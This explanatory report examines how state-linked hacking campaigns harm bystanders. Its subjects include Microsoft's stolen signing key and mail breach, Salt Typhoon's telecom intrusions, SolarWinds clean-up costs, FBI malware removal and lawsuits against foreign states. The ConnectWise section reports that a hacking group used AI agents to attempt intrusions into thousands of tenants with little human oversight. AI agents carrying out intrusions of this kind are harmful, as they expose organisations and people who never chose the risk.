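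The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, keep the logs for at least six months, and give them to customers free of charge. It noted that Microsoft had until recently charged for detailed logs. Free logs would have helped Commerce and the British victims a good deal, but they would have helped other customers only if somebody had time to read them.

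An Orion customer could find out whether it had downloaded the tampered update, take the server offline and search its own network for intruders. This could be expensive, but the customer controlled it. A bystander in Exchange Online, by contrast, had installed nothing, so it had nothing to remove. Microsoft revoked the key, fixed the check and told customers that they did not need to do anything.

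This kept the number of burdened parties low, which was an advantage over SolarWinds. Customers also could not control how long they remained exposed. Prompt updates, strong passwords or a good security team would not have kept the group out, because none of them affected Microsoft's signing key.

### How the key got out

Microsoft does not know how the group obtained the key. Its engineers drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer capable of breaking the encryption. In September 2023 the company gave a probable explanation: a signing system crashed in April 2021, a snapshot of its memory included the key by mistake, staff moved the snapshot to a less protected network, and the group then reached it through an engineer's account.

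Nobody has found a snapshot containing the key. Microsoft realised soon after publishing its explanation that it lacked this evidence. It told the Board in November but did not correct the public version until March 2024. In the correction, Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that an operational error let the key out and that the group found it through the engineer's account.

The group broke into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, using the laptop of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought the year before, and looked for documents about identity systems. The Board found no direct evidence connecting this intrusion to the stolen key, and thought the uncertainty made matters worse for customers. If Microsoft does not know how the thief got in, it cannot be sure it has closed the way in. The Board also could not rule out the theft of other keys. Microsoft has since replaced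 its other signing keys, which would protect customers against future use of an old key but would not reveal whether anybody had already used one.

### Customers' correspondence in Microsoft's own mailboxes

Customers also share secrets with their cloud provider, sometimes more than they should. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers, a group it calls Midnight Blizzard, had broken into its corporate email. The US government identifies the group as the SVR, the service behind the SolarWinds campaign. According to TechTarget, the intrusion began in November and Microsoft found it on 12 January.

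The stolen mail included correspondence with US federal agencies. Some customers had emailed passwords or other login details to Microsoft, and the hackers tried to use them to get into those customers' systems. CISA's *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive of 2 April 2024, called this a "grave and unacceptable risk". The hackers also made up to ten times as many attempts to guess passwords in February as in January.

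The directive gave affected agencies until the end of April to work out what their stolen correspondence contained and how much damage it could do. Agencies whose login details had leaked had to replace them and search their records for signs of misuse. The affected agencies depended on Microsoft for much of the information about which emails to examine. This resembled the SolarWinds clean-up more than the 2023 case, because customers had work to do even if the Russians never entered their systems.

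The directive applied only to civilian federal agencies, so it gave no orders or help to companies or foreign ministries that had emailed passwords to Microsoft. A Microsoft spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the company was working with customers as it discovered secrets in the stolen mail (also reported in Defense One, 2024). That must have been slow, since someone had to find each secret in the emails before its owner could know to change it.

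The barriers between tenants did not protect customers here either, because the hackers were reading Microsoft's copy of the correspondence. An organisation could have kept its cloud account secure and still had a password stolen from old messages with technical support.

### Another way across in 2025

In November 2023 Microsoft began a security overhaul, the Secure Future Initiative. More than a year and a half later, Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID that could have given an attacker control of nearly every tenant. It scored 10 out of 10 for severity. Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that the flaw had gone unnoticed throughout the overhaul.

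In 2025 an older Microsoft service failed to check which tenant a token came from, much as the mail service in 2023 had failed to check whether a key was for consumers or businesses. The 2025 flaw could be exploited without a stolen key.

An attacker could have read a tenant's directory, including staff's personal details and some keys for unlocking encrypted laptops, without leaving a trace in the victim's logs. The old service did not record individual requests, and Mollema knew of no customer with access to a trial version of such records. The State Department's method of catching the 2023 group would therefore not have caught an attacker who only read the directory. Changes usually left a record, but it would have looked like the work of the tenant's own administrator unless a defender knew what to look for.

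Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after Mollema reported it in July 2025 and found no sign of abuse in its internal records. This was a much better outcome than in 2023, but customers again had to rely on Microsoft's records to learn whether they had been harmed. They also depended on a researcher choosing to report the flaw instead of using or selling it.

Microsoft runs separate national clouds for certain governments, with their own signing keys, and customers there were probably out of reach. Mollema thought an attacker in the ordinary public cloud was unlikely to be able to cross into them, but had no access to those clouds and could not test this. If Mollema was right, separate keys did contain the damage, but mainly for governments with their own cloud. Tenants within the same national cloud would probably still have been exposed to one another.

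### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft corrected the code that developers use to check tokens, so that it now also checks whether a key is valid for the type of account. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company announced in September 2024 that it had moved the signing keys for both identity systems into hardware security modules, which are specialised devices for storing and using keys, and had automated key replacement. By April 2025 it had also moved the consumer signing service into better-protected virtual machines and was moving the Entra ID signing service.

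Charlie Bell, then head of security at Microsoft, said these steps addressed the methods "that we suspect the actor used", according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025). Microsoft still had not established how the key was stolen.

The new measures make keys harder to steal and limit how long a stolen one stays useful, but they do not by themselves limit how many customers' mail a working key can open. The Board had recommended tying keys to individual customers for that purpose. The Entra ID flaw, which appeared after the keys had moved, also shows that protecting a key is not enough if a service accepts a token from the wrong tenant.

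Progress on the wider overhaul has been steady but incomplete. In April 2025 Microsoft reported that five of its 28 security objectives were nearly complete. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) put three at their target, three close to it and twelve well advanced, which leaves ten further behind if the list still has 28. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) also reports 98.7 per cent for "cross-boundary credential isolation", presumably a measure of how well it stops a login secret for one environment from working in another. That is high, but even a small gap could still matter, because the 2023 group needed only one key.

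### ConnectWise in October 2026

A recent intrusion reached thousands of tenants through a supplier instead of through Microsoft's own systems. The supplier, ConnectWise, makes software for companies that run other firms' IT, including a cloud backup service for Microsoft 365. In October 2026, hackers took over identities that ConnectWise applications used to log in to customers' tenants. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the intrusion to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state.

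The group used ARTEX, an open-source program in which AI agents carry out a break-in with little human help. It tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, making 2,900 attempts a minute. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it as a target, according to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026).

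EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) reports that the group attempted to sign in at 2,250 tenants and that Microsoft described further activity in only some of them. The figure is therefore closer to the number of tenants exposed than the number accessed, though some headlines gave the impression that the hackers had broken into all of them.

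The speed matters because intruders' limited time partly protected bystanders in earlier cases. Going through thousands of organisations by hand takes a large staff, so a spy agency has to choose. With AI agents, trying every tenant takes very little more effort than trying a few. The risk of detection may still persuade a patient service to be selective, as Microsoft thinks it did in 2023, though Storm-0940 was apparently willing to be conspicuous.

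Unlike the bystanders in the Exchange Online intrusion, ConnectWise's customers each had to check the applications in their own tenant, including those unrelated to ConnectWise. Storm-0940 often adds its own login secrets to other applications in a tenant, so disconnecting the backup service might not remove the group's access.

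## Intrusions into telephone and internet carriers

Telephone and internet carriers handle the communications of many people who are not their customers. When a patient calls a doctor, the patient's carrier records the doctor's number, even if the doctor uses a different carrier. An email between two countries may cross a carrier's network in a third country without the sender or recipient knowing. An intruder in a carrier's network can therefore collect data about people who never chose to depend on that carrier.

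The best-known intrusion of this kind came to light in 2024. Hackers whom the US government links to Chinese intelligence broke into at least nine American carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, and into others in dozens of countries. The campaign is known as Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for the group.

### What a carrier holds

Carriers keep call records, which show who called whom, when and for how long. A mobile network must also keep track of each phone's approximate location to choose a mast for delivering the next call. Its systems can therefore trace the owner's movements all day, even if the owner makes no calls.

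The carrier also transmits the communications themselves, so it can listen to ordinary calls and read ordinary text messages. Most websites and many messaging apps encrypt what they send, so an intruder who copies internet traffic usually cannot read it, but can still see which addresses are in contact, when, and how much data they exchange. Switching to an encrypted app does not hide a phone's location from the network that serves it.

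A carrier's routers direct traffic between networks. At one American carrier, the Salt Typhoon hackers reportedly took over a management account that could reach more than 100,000 routers and lacked multi-factor authentication. Such an account is roughly equivalent to a cloud's control plane, and whoever holds it can reach every subscriber whose traffic passes through those routers.

### Finding a few officials among millions of subscribers

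The hackers mainly wanted the communications of officials and politicians. Tucker (2024), in *Chinese hacking campaign hit a 9th U.S. telecom firm, White House says*, reported that, according to Anne Neuberger, they aimed to identify who owned the phones and then, if the owners were "government targets of interest", to spy on their texts and calls. That means going through a great many other people's records, and Neuberger said that a large number of those affected were in the Washington area.

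Fortune's *Salt Typhoon Chinese hacking campaign spreads to hundreds of firms* (2025) reported that the hackers took more than a million call records, while targeting the calls and texts of just over 100 Americans, including Donald Trump. That is roughly 10,000 records for each person targeted. According to some accounts, the records came from more than a million users, which would make the number of records much larger.

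The exposure ratio therefore depends on which data one has in mind. Neuberger said that the hackers could "geolocate millions of individuals" and record calls at will, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *US adds 9th telcom to list of companies hacked*. Suppose, at the low end, that "millions" means two million people, that the hackers listened to 100 of them, and that they took the call records of one million. Counting people instead of organisations gives

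exposure ratio for calls and texts = 2,000,000 / 100 = 20,000

exposure ratio for call records = 2,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 2

The operation can fairly be called very selective by the first ratio and indiscriminate by the second. The White House stressed its selectivity in December 2024, when Neuberger said the hackers had stolen the communications of only a small number of people, as Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024) reported.

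Even an intruder who monitors only selected targets will expose bystanders, because every call involves someone else. If each of 100 targets is in touch with 200 people over a year, the intruder learns of up to 20,000 contacts. If the intruder also looks up whom those contacts call, at 200 people each, the total could reach four million before allowing for overlaps. Most of these people have nothing to do with government, but their records may still show calls to a divorce lawyer or a cancer clinic. They can change a stolen password, but not their call history.

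### Wiretap systems

American law requires carriers to build their networks so that police can tap a line when a court authorises it. The wiretap system holds a list of the numbers under surveillance, which is very useful to a foreign spy service because it shows which of its agents American authorities have noticed.

The Salt Typhoon hackers got into these systems. In an interview in the Daily Herald's *FBI warns Chinese hacking campaign has expanded, reaching 80 countries*, Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, said they took call records and some law-enforcement directives. With these they could map who was calling whom and learn whom the United States suspected of spying. Other reports say the hackers obtained a nearly complete list of tapped numbers.

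The wiretap systems were a valuable find, but a US official quoted by Lyons (2024), a reporter for The Register, said that the campaign had begun with "much broader aims".

The bystanders include people the police investigated but never charged, and anyone who called a tapped line. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued at the time that no back door can be limited to the people it is meant for. The argument is strong in this case because a foreign intelligence service got into wiretap systems that the carriers had built for the police.

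### How the hackers moved between carriers

The fullest technical account is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory from the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI that agencies from 12 other countries joined. It links the intrusions to at least three Chinese companies that sell services to China's army and Ministry of State Security.

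The hackers mostly used publicly known flaws in routers and other network equipment, and the agencies had not seen them use flaws unknown to the manufacturers. Once inside a router, they could make it copy the traffic of particular customers. They also captured network administrators' logins and used trusted links between companies to move from one network to another.

The agencies warn that the hackers may break into a device regardless of who owns it. A firm that holds nothing of interest to China can still have a router that gives the hackers a route to an organisation that does. The firm then has to clean up the router, and until then attacks on other organisations may appear to come from the firm.

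The agencies caution that responding to the intruders in one network may prompt them to hide better in others, since they often watched a victim's mail or its administrators' accounts for signs of discovery. The agencies therefore recommend finding every way in before closing them all at once. T-Mobile, which caught its intruders early, used a blunter method. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system in a data centre near Seattle, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

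Nobody has shown publicly that the hackers are gone from the other carriers. AT&T and Verizon said in December 2024 that they had contained the intrusion, but in August 2025 Leatherman warned that the hackers had left hidden ways back in. As of February 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell was still asking for the security assessments the two companies had commissioned. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which reported in detail on the 2023 email case, was investigating Salt Typhoon when the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board in January 2025, so no comparable report exists.

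*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a report that CISA commissioned in 2022 and kept from the public for four years. The report warned that American networks "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world" and that this was not yet widely understood. Senator Ron Wyden says that earlier publication would have let Congress impose security standards in time to prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks, but that may be too hopeful. One of the main weaknesses the report identified was SS7, an old system that carriers use to exchange instructions about calls and roaming. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 only for some early reconnaissance and got into the networks another way. Mandatory standards might also have covered the routers, but that would have depended on what Congress wrote.

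A House of Representatives inquiry in August 2026 examined Chinese carriers operating in the United States. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that three state-owned firms had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections there, and that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers. According to *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026), the inquiry tied these footholds to the Salt Typhoon hack. A network's appearance on a route is weak evidence by itself, since internet traffic passes through many networks whose owners know nothing about it.

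### Targeted, notified or compromised

In August 2025 the FBI released new figures for the campaign, and news reports were inconsistent about whether the figures counted targets or breaches. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025) reported that the hackers had targeted some 80 countries, while TechRepublic's *Salt Typhoon Cyber Spies Breached 80+ Nations, FBI Warns* (2025) reported that they had breached that many. TechRepublic described more than 200 American organisations as targeted, whereas the Daily Herald's article described the campaign as "striking" at least 200, which suggests that the hackers got in.

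The FBI also notified about 600 organisations that the group had shown interest in their systems. ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations* gave the number as 60, probably by mistake.

| Figure | What it counts | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | US carriers, December 2024 | Compromised |
| About 200 | US organisations | Compromised, though some reports say targeted |
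| About 600 | Organisations the FBI contacted | Notified, and not necessarily compromised |
| About 80 | Countries | Targeted, with an unknown number compromised |
| Over 1 million | Call records | Taken |
| Over 100 | Americans | Targeted for their calls and texts |

The 600 organisations may include foreign ones, so subtracting 200 from 600 does not give the number that kept the hackers out. The figures also don't show how many people were exposed. AT&T and Verizon each serve more than 100 million mobile lines, and nobody has said publicly how many of those the hackers could have reached.

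Sources also differ on when the group's activity began, with Leatherman dating it to at least 2019 and the joint advisory to at least 2021. Both may be right, because the advisory covers a set of intrusions that only partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon.

### Traffic between two other countries

A Kenyan company's email to a supplier in Brazil may pass through carriers in Europe or the United States because of how cables and commercial agreements route traffic. An intruder who controls a router along the way can copy the message there without entering any network in Kenya or Brazil. Neither company would find evidence of this in its own logs. They are also unlikely to receive a warning, because they are not customers of the compromised carrier, which may not know who they are. In the 2023 email case, the provider knew who its tenants were.

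The hackers behind Salt Typhoon were well placed to copy traffic between third countries, though how much they copied is unknown. According to the joint advisory, they concentrated on the large backbone routers of major carriers and on the routers that connect carriers to their customers. They also abused peering connections, the direct links over which carriers exchange traffic, to move stolen data out.

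Traffic can also pass through a carrier that would not normally handle it. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and they usually accept these announcements as true, so a false one can misdirect traffic. iVerify's *Abusing Data in the Middle* cites a US government investigation which found that China Telecom had misrouted American internet traffic through China, where the authorities could have intercepted it. iVerify sells phone security software, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the danger. False announcements can also be accidental, but the risk to the people whose traffic is misrouted is much the same.

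Mobile networks depend on a similar trust. A phone from one country works in another because its home carrier accepts instructions from foreign carriers about where the phone is and how to reach it. *Bad Connection* (2026), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, began with odd events around a single subscriber in late 2024 and uncovered wider campaigns to track people's locations. Citizen Lab concluded that spies are exploiting, without consequence, the infrastructure that carriers built to make international connections easy.

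*Hacked Asian Telcos Used to Intercept Taiwanese Calls and Texts* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a case from November 2026 involving a group that the telecoms-security firm Enea calls SilentAir. The group hijacked equipment at carriers in at least six Asian countries and used it against subscribers in a dozen other countries and territories, mainly Taiwan. It targeted a handful of people in some months and several thousand in others. Some targets received login codes by text moments after the interception began, so the group was probably trying to break into their other accounts.

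The Taiwanese subscribers had no dealings with the hijacked carriers, and their own carriers may not have been breached. Enea has high confidence that a state was behind SilentAir but low confidence in a link to China. It bases that link on the choice of targets, the working hours and the lulls over Chinese holidays. It does not attribute the activity to Salt Typhoon.

### Norway and Singapore

The *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) from Norway's security service, the PST, names Salt Typhoon as an example of hackers who have broken into vulnerable network devices at Norwegian organisations. It does not give the number of organisations or identify them as carriers. It adds that Chinese hackers use Norwegian routers and servers for operations against other countries, though it does not attribute those operations to Salt Typhoon in particular. A Norwegian firm whose equipment is hacked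 can thus become an unwitting part of an intrusion elsewhere.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026) describes a campaign by a different group, UNC3886, against all four of the country's major carriers. Unlike the hackers in the joint advisory, this group used a flaw for which no patch existed, and it installed software to hide its presence. The agency named no country, but Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, calls UNC3886 a "suspected China-nexus espionage actor", according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore says UNC3886 cyberattack hit four major telcos in 2025* (2026). The joint advisory does not list UNC3886 among its groups, so it would be a mistake to count Singapore among Salt Typhoon's victims.

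The hackers took a small amount of technical data about the networks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore found no evidence that they had reached customers' records or disrupted service. *CSA's Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* repeats the finding about customers. These findings are reassuring but not conclusive, because the group was good at covering its tracks. Even without evidence that customers' records were accessed, the response was the largest cyber response in the country's history, with more than 100 people from six government agencies working with the carriers over eleven months.

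### Was the campaign outside the norms of espionage?

American officials accept that states spy on one another, but they object that Salt Typhoon was indiscriminate. Leatherman told The Washington Post that the targeting of critical infrastructure around the world went "well outside the norms of cyberspace operations". He said that the Chinese companies could choose their own targets, and that this led to an excessive number of victims, including hotels and transport firms.

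Chinese officials have called the allegations disinformation and said that Beijing opposes "cyber theft in all forms", and China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of smearing the country. Because it denies the allegations entirely, China has taken no position on whether such a campaign would be acceptable.

Western agencies have also broken into shared networks. Two cases became public in 2013 through documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists. In September Der Spiegel reported that GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, had broken into Belgacom, Belgium's largest carrier, whose customers included the European Commission and the European Parliament. GCHQ targeted individual engineers and sent their browsers fake copies of web pages that installed malware on their computers. It wanted access to Belgacom's international subsidiary, which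 carries roaming traffic for mobile operators in many countries, because it hoped to reach the phones of people travelling abroad.

GCHQ chose its entry point carefully, but it gained potential access to subscribers of any operator that used the subsidiary. Most of those subscribers had probably never heard of Belgacom. Belgium was also Britain's ally in NATO and its partner in the European Union. Britain has never publicly confirmed the operation.

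The second case involved much more data. In October 2013 The Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ were secretly copying data from the private cables between Google's data centres and from those between Yahoo's. The companies encrypted connections between their users and their data centres but had left much of the traffic between the centres unencrypted. In one 30-day period the NSA took in more than 181 million new records, some of which included the content of messages. The agency replied that it concentrated on valid foreign intelligence targets. It also denied having access to the companies' servers. This did not contradict the report, because tapping a cable does not require entering a server.

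These precedents weaken the American claim. The NSA programme took 181 million records in a month, while Salt Typhoon took more than a million call records. The units differ, but Salt Typhoon's collection was hardly outside the norm set by the NSA. Filtering does not distinguish the two operations either. The NSA copied a great deal of data and then searched it for its targets, and Salt Typhoon's hackers seem to have gone through a great many call records to find about 100 people worth listening to.

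In January 2014 President Obama limited the purposes for which the United States could use data it collected in bulk, and extended some privacy protections to foreigners. A defender of the American position could cite these changes as evidence that standards have risen since 2013. They did restrain how the data could be used, but they left bulk collection in place. One of the permitted purposes was countering foreign espionage, which also describes Salt Typhoon's interest in the FBI's wiretap lists.

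Leatherman's point about contractors is better. Nothing in the Belgacom or data-centre reports suggests that GCHQ or the NSA let private firms choose their own victims. Norway's PST describes Chinese contractors much as the Justice Department did in the Exchange Server case, and adds that even Chinese intelligence may not have wanted every intrusion in Norway. The risk to bystanders depends partly on who controls the access, as in the dispute over whether SolarWinds was responsible espionage.

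The United States can therefore reasonably object to delegating target selection to companies that profit from having more victims, but it has weak grounds for objecting to the mass collection of bystanders' data. Whether either practice breaks international law depends partly on how states understand sovereignty, and they disagree about that.

Google and Yahoo responded to the disclosures by encrypting the links between their data centres, which protected all their users against that kind of tap without the users having to do anything. Carriers can encrypt more of their traffic too, but they need access to call records and phone locations to run the network.

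## What bystanders pay and whether they can recover it

The *Report on the SolarWinds Cyber Espionage Attack* (2021) by the New York State Department of Financial Services gives the most detailed account of how exposed organisations responded to one of these intrusions. The department questioned banks, insurers and similar companies after SolarWinds disclosed the back door in Orion. The report covers 88 companies that were running a vulnerable version of Orion on the day of the disclosure. By April 2021, no company the department supervised had reported that the hackers used their access.

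### One insurer in December 2020

A mid-sized insurer among the 88 companies might have learned on Sunday 13 December, from SolarWinds or the news, that its copy of Orion contained a back door, which had probably been on its network since the spring. The obvious step would have been to disconnect Orion, but that would have left its IT staff unable to monitor the network. Of the 88, 66 disconnected Orion and 64 installed patches, so at least 42 did both. Fourteen replaced Orion.

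The insurer then has to find out whether anyone used the back door to get in. All 88 companies searched their systems and logs. A search that finds nothing still leaves some doubt, because the logs may be incomplete and this intruder was good at hiding. How much more to spend is then a matter of judgement, and five companies went as far as rebuilding their servers.

The regulator advised companies to plan for resetting the login details of everyone who uses affected systems and restoring machines from backups that predate the intrusion. Because Orion was so widely connected, there could be many logins to reset. If a company installed the tampered update between March and June 2020, its last clean backup would have been six to nine months old, and staff would have had to restore later changes some other way.

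State rules also require the insurer to notify the regulator, and its lawyers have to work out whether it must notify policyholders too. It found no sign of theft, but it cannot promise them that nothing was stolen.

On Christmas Eve SolarWinds announced a second weakness in Orion, called Supernova, which affected more versions of the program than the back door did. Of the 88 companies, 52 ran versions that contained Supernova but not the back door. By 20 December, 47 of those had already disconnected or repaired Orion because the announcement of the back door had left them unsure of the program. An intrusion can therefore burden organisations that the intruder could not have reached.

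These were regulated financial companies with a supervisor asking questions, so they probably reacted faster than most Orion customers. They were also reporting on themselves. Recovery could take longer for other organisations, up to eighteen months according to an estimate cited in *The SolarWinds hack: Lessons for international humanitarian organizations* (Marelli, 2022). The Exchange Server campaign had similar effects. The European Banking Authority, which took its email offline, said there was no evidence that anyone had stolen information, according to Decision Marketing's *UK firms issued red alert as Microsoft hack escalates*.

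### Estimates of the cost

The New York regulator did not estimate the cost of any of this work. Two widely reported cost figures for the SolarWinds intrusion differ greatly, and both come from companies with a commercial interest.

The lower figure appears in Bitsight's *The Financial Impact of SolarWinds*. In January 2021, Bitsight, which rates companies' security, and Kovrr, which models cyber risk, estimated insured losses at $90 million. They priced each part of the cost, such as forensic work and public relations, mostly from past insurance claims, according to a company's location, industry and size. They used Microsoft's early count of about 40 compromised companies as a minimum. The two firms sell this kind of modelling to insurers and published the estimate while announcing their partnership. Bloomberg Law's *Insurers’ Bill for SolarWinds Hack Estimated at Just $90 Million* (2021)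 compared the estimate with more than $3 billion for NotPetya and noted that federal agencies typically do not buy cyber insurance.

The higher figure comes from a survey of 473 people responsible for IT security in the United States, Britain and Singapore. TechRepublic's *SolarWinds attack cost affected companies an average of 12 million* (2021) reported an average cost of 11 per cent of annual revenue, or about $12 million per company. The security company IronNet commissioned the survey from a research firm, according to Frontier Enterprise, and had an interest in a large number. If the average held for all 18,000 customers that downloaded the update, the total would be

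$12 million × 18,000 = $216 billion

This figure is about 70 times the insured losses from NotPetya, which wrecked computers on a large scale, so it cannot be right even with a generous allowance for uninsured losses. About 85 per cent of respondents reported at least a small impact from SolarWinds, so they may have counted any security spending that the news prompted.

Bitsight and Kovrr's figure is more careful, but it leaves out most of what bystanders spend. Suppose each of the 18,000 customers used 80 hours of its own staff's time, at $75 an hour:

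18,000 × 80 × $75 = $108 million

The hours and the wage are invented but modest, and the resulting cost already exceeds the whole insured loss. Very little of that cost would appear in an insurance claim.

No reliable total of bystanders' costs exists for SolarWinds, and there seems to be none for the Exchange Server, Exchange Online or telecommunications campaigns either. Companies seldom publish what their own staff's time cost, and some harm never produces a bill. Coco, Dias and van Benthem (2022) argue in *Illegal* that the SolarWinds operation undermined public trust in software updates. That could prove expensive, because a company that reacts by updating less often will be easier for ordinary criminals to break into. The New York companies that still had the back door in December had already skipped two patches, from August and October, that would have removed it.

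### The FBI removes back doors, in the United States only

In April 2021 the FBI deleted web shells from hundreds of hacked, privately owned Exchange servers in the United States. The owners had not asked for this, and the FBI told them afterwards.

In its warrant application, included in the US Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), the FBI said agents would use passwords they already had to connect to each web shell, copy it as evidence and send a command that made the server delete it. They had tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert to make sure it would do no other damage. The FBI argued that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove the web shells themselves, because the files had unusual names and locations or the owners lacked the skill.

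According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021), agents did not patch the servers or look for other malware, so owners still had to do both. Agents notified owners by email or asked internet providers to pass the message on. Some victims of the 2023 intrusion mistook genuine warnings for spam, and some of the Exchange server owners may well have done the same.

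In *No Server Left Behind*, Iftimie (2021), a former national security official at the department, thought this operation was the first to use its criminal-law powers to enter victims' own computers on a wide scale and remove malware. Iftimie approved because the operation was narrow, had a judge's permission and helped many small and medium-sized businesses that were no match for the hackers, but acknowledged that police do not normally enter a crime victim's home with a warrant when they could knock on the door. Asking first still leaves some machines infected, though. In 2011 the authorities fought Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, by having internet providers warn the owners, and the number of infected machines fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000, according to Lawfare.

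The FBI asked for permission to enter only servers in the United States, although its application cited reports of at least 60,000 compromised Microsoft customers worldwide. Since 2016 a single American judge has been able to authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts, but only within the United States. If agents had deleted a file from a server in Germany without German consent, they would have made another unauthorised entry into a foreign computer. The application left the FBI free to share what it learned with foreign authorities.

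Owners elsewhere therefore depended on their own governments. iGuRu's *More than 3.000 email servers remain at risk in the UK* (2021) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found malware on 2,300 machines and helped businesses remove it. The Centre later said it had given tailored advice to more than 70 organisations. Some foreign owners did get help, but those who ignored the warnings, or lived in a country without such an agency, kept the web shell.

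Governments have since shown that they can coordinate a clean-up. French police and the French security company Sekoia led an operation against Chinese malware called PlugX, which the US Department of Justice announced in January 2025 in *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The police took over the hackers' control system and used it to make the malware delete itself. The American part covered about 4,258 computers and networks, according to Courthouse News Service, and still needed American court orders.

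### Organisations that depend on being trusted

Humanitarian organisations can suffer harm that cleaning up after an intrusion cannot repair. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), for example, visits detainees and works on both sides of a front line. Its staff are safe largely because the warring parties accept that it does not take sides. Detainees and witnesses also tell it things in confidence, sometimes about the people holding them. If they doubt that it can keep those confidences, they may stop talking, even if no one has read its files.

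The ICRC generally does not put an office in or near a military base, and it keeps its vehicles well away from military convoys. Marelli compares relying on the same software suppliers as a great power to having an office inside the base. The base looks well protected, but a rocket aimed at the soldiers could also hit the office, and people outside may begin to wonder whose side the ICRC is on.

The first half of the comparison is convincing, since SolarWinds exposed customers regardless of who they were. The second half is more speculative, and Marelli concedes that it may be a stretch to say that using such suppliers calls an organisation's neutrality into question. The article also does not report that the SolarWinds hackers accessed the ICRC's data. In a separate intrusion, disclosed in early 2022, unknown hackers may have accessed the personal data of half a million vulnerable people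 in an ICRC system for reuniting families. That was a direct attack rather than collateral harm, but it indicates the kind of data a shared supplier could expose.

International organisations' legal immunities can prevent a government from obtaining their files through its courts, but are of little use against hacking, which bypasses the courts. Marelli considers whether humanitarian organisations could use different suppliers from those used by likely targets, and concludes that there is no workable alternative yet.

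### Suing the foreign state

A bystander might first try to recover its losses from the state that caused them. The main obstacle is state immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally do not try another country. Many countries make an exception for injury or damage caused on their own territory, but the hacker is usually in another country.

American courts have read the exception to require that the entire wrong occur in the United States, according to Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk (2026), in *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*. A claim over a hack run from Moscow or Shanghai therefore normally fails.

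British law is now more favourable to victims. The UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026) concerned two Bahraini dissidents living in Britain, who say that Bahrain's agents infected their computers with spyware from 2011 and that learning of it in 2014 caused them psychiatric harm. On 27 July 2026 the court ruled by three to two that Bahrain had no immunity. The UK's state immunity statute removes immunity for personal injury or damage to property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". The majority held that hacking a computer in Britain counts as an act in Britain even if the hacker is abroad, and compared it to causing an explosion with a drone controlled from another country.

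Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought that agents act where they type their commands and that only the effects occur in Britain. He found no example of a state denying immunity when the agent was outside its territory, and concluded that the ruling put Britain in breach of international law. The majority saw a reasonable basis for its reading but did not decide what customary international law requires. WilmerHale's *UK Supreme Court Holds That Foreign States Carrying Out Spyware and Hacking* (2026) notes that Singapore and Australia modelled their laws on the British one, so courts there may have to choose between the two views.

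The dissidents still have to prove their case, because the court only assumed their allegations to be true. Another claimant, the London-based Saudi satirist Ghanem Al-Masarir, won his case earlier in 2026. The High Court awarded him about £100,000 for psychiatric injury from spyware and more than £2.5 million for lost earnings. Saudi Arabia had stopped defending the case by then, so it is still unclear how such a claim would fare against a state that contested it. Collecting the money may be even harder, because state property is separately protected from seizure.

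All these claimants alleged that a government had targeted them individually. The ruling offers much less to a bystander, and almost nothing to a bystander organisation. Anstis and colleagues note that the exception does not cover claims for economic loss or exposed private information alone. A company cannot suffer psychiatric injury, and its spending on investigators and new passwords is economic loss. WilmerHale expects claims over cyberattacks that damage property, but copying files usually leaves the machine working.

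Cloud customers may also find it much harder to argue that the hacking took place in Britain. The dissidents' computers were in Britain, but a British firm's mailbox may be stored in a data centre in Ireland or the Netherlands, and the firm may not know which.

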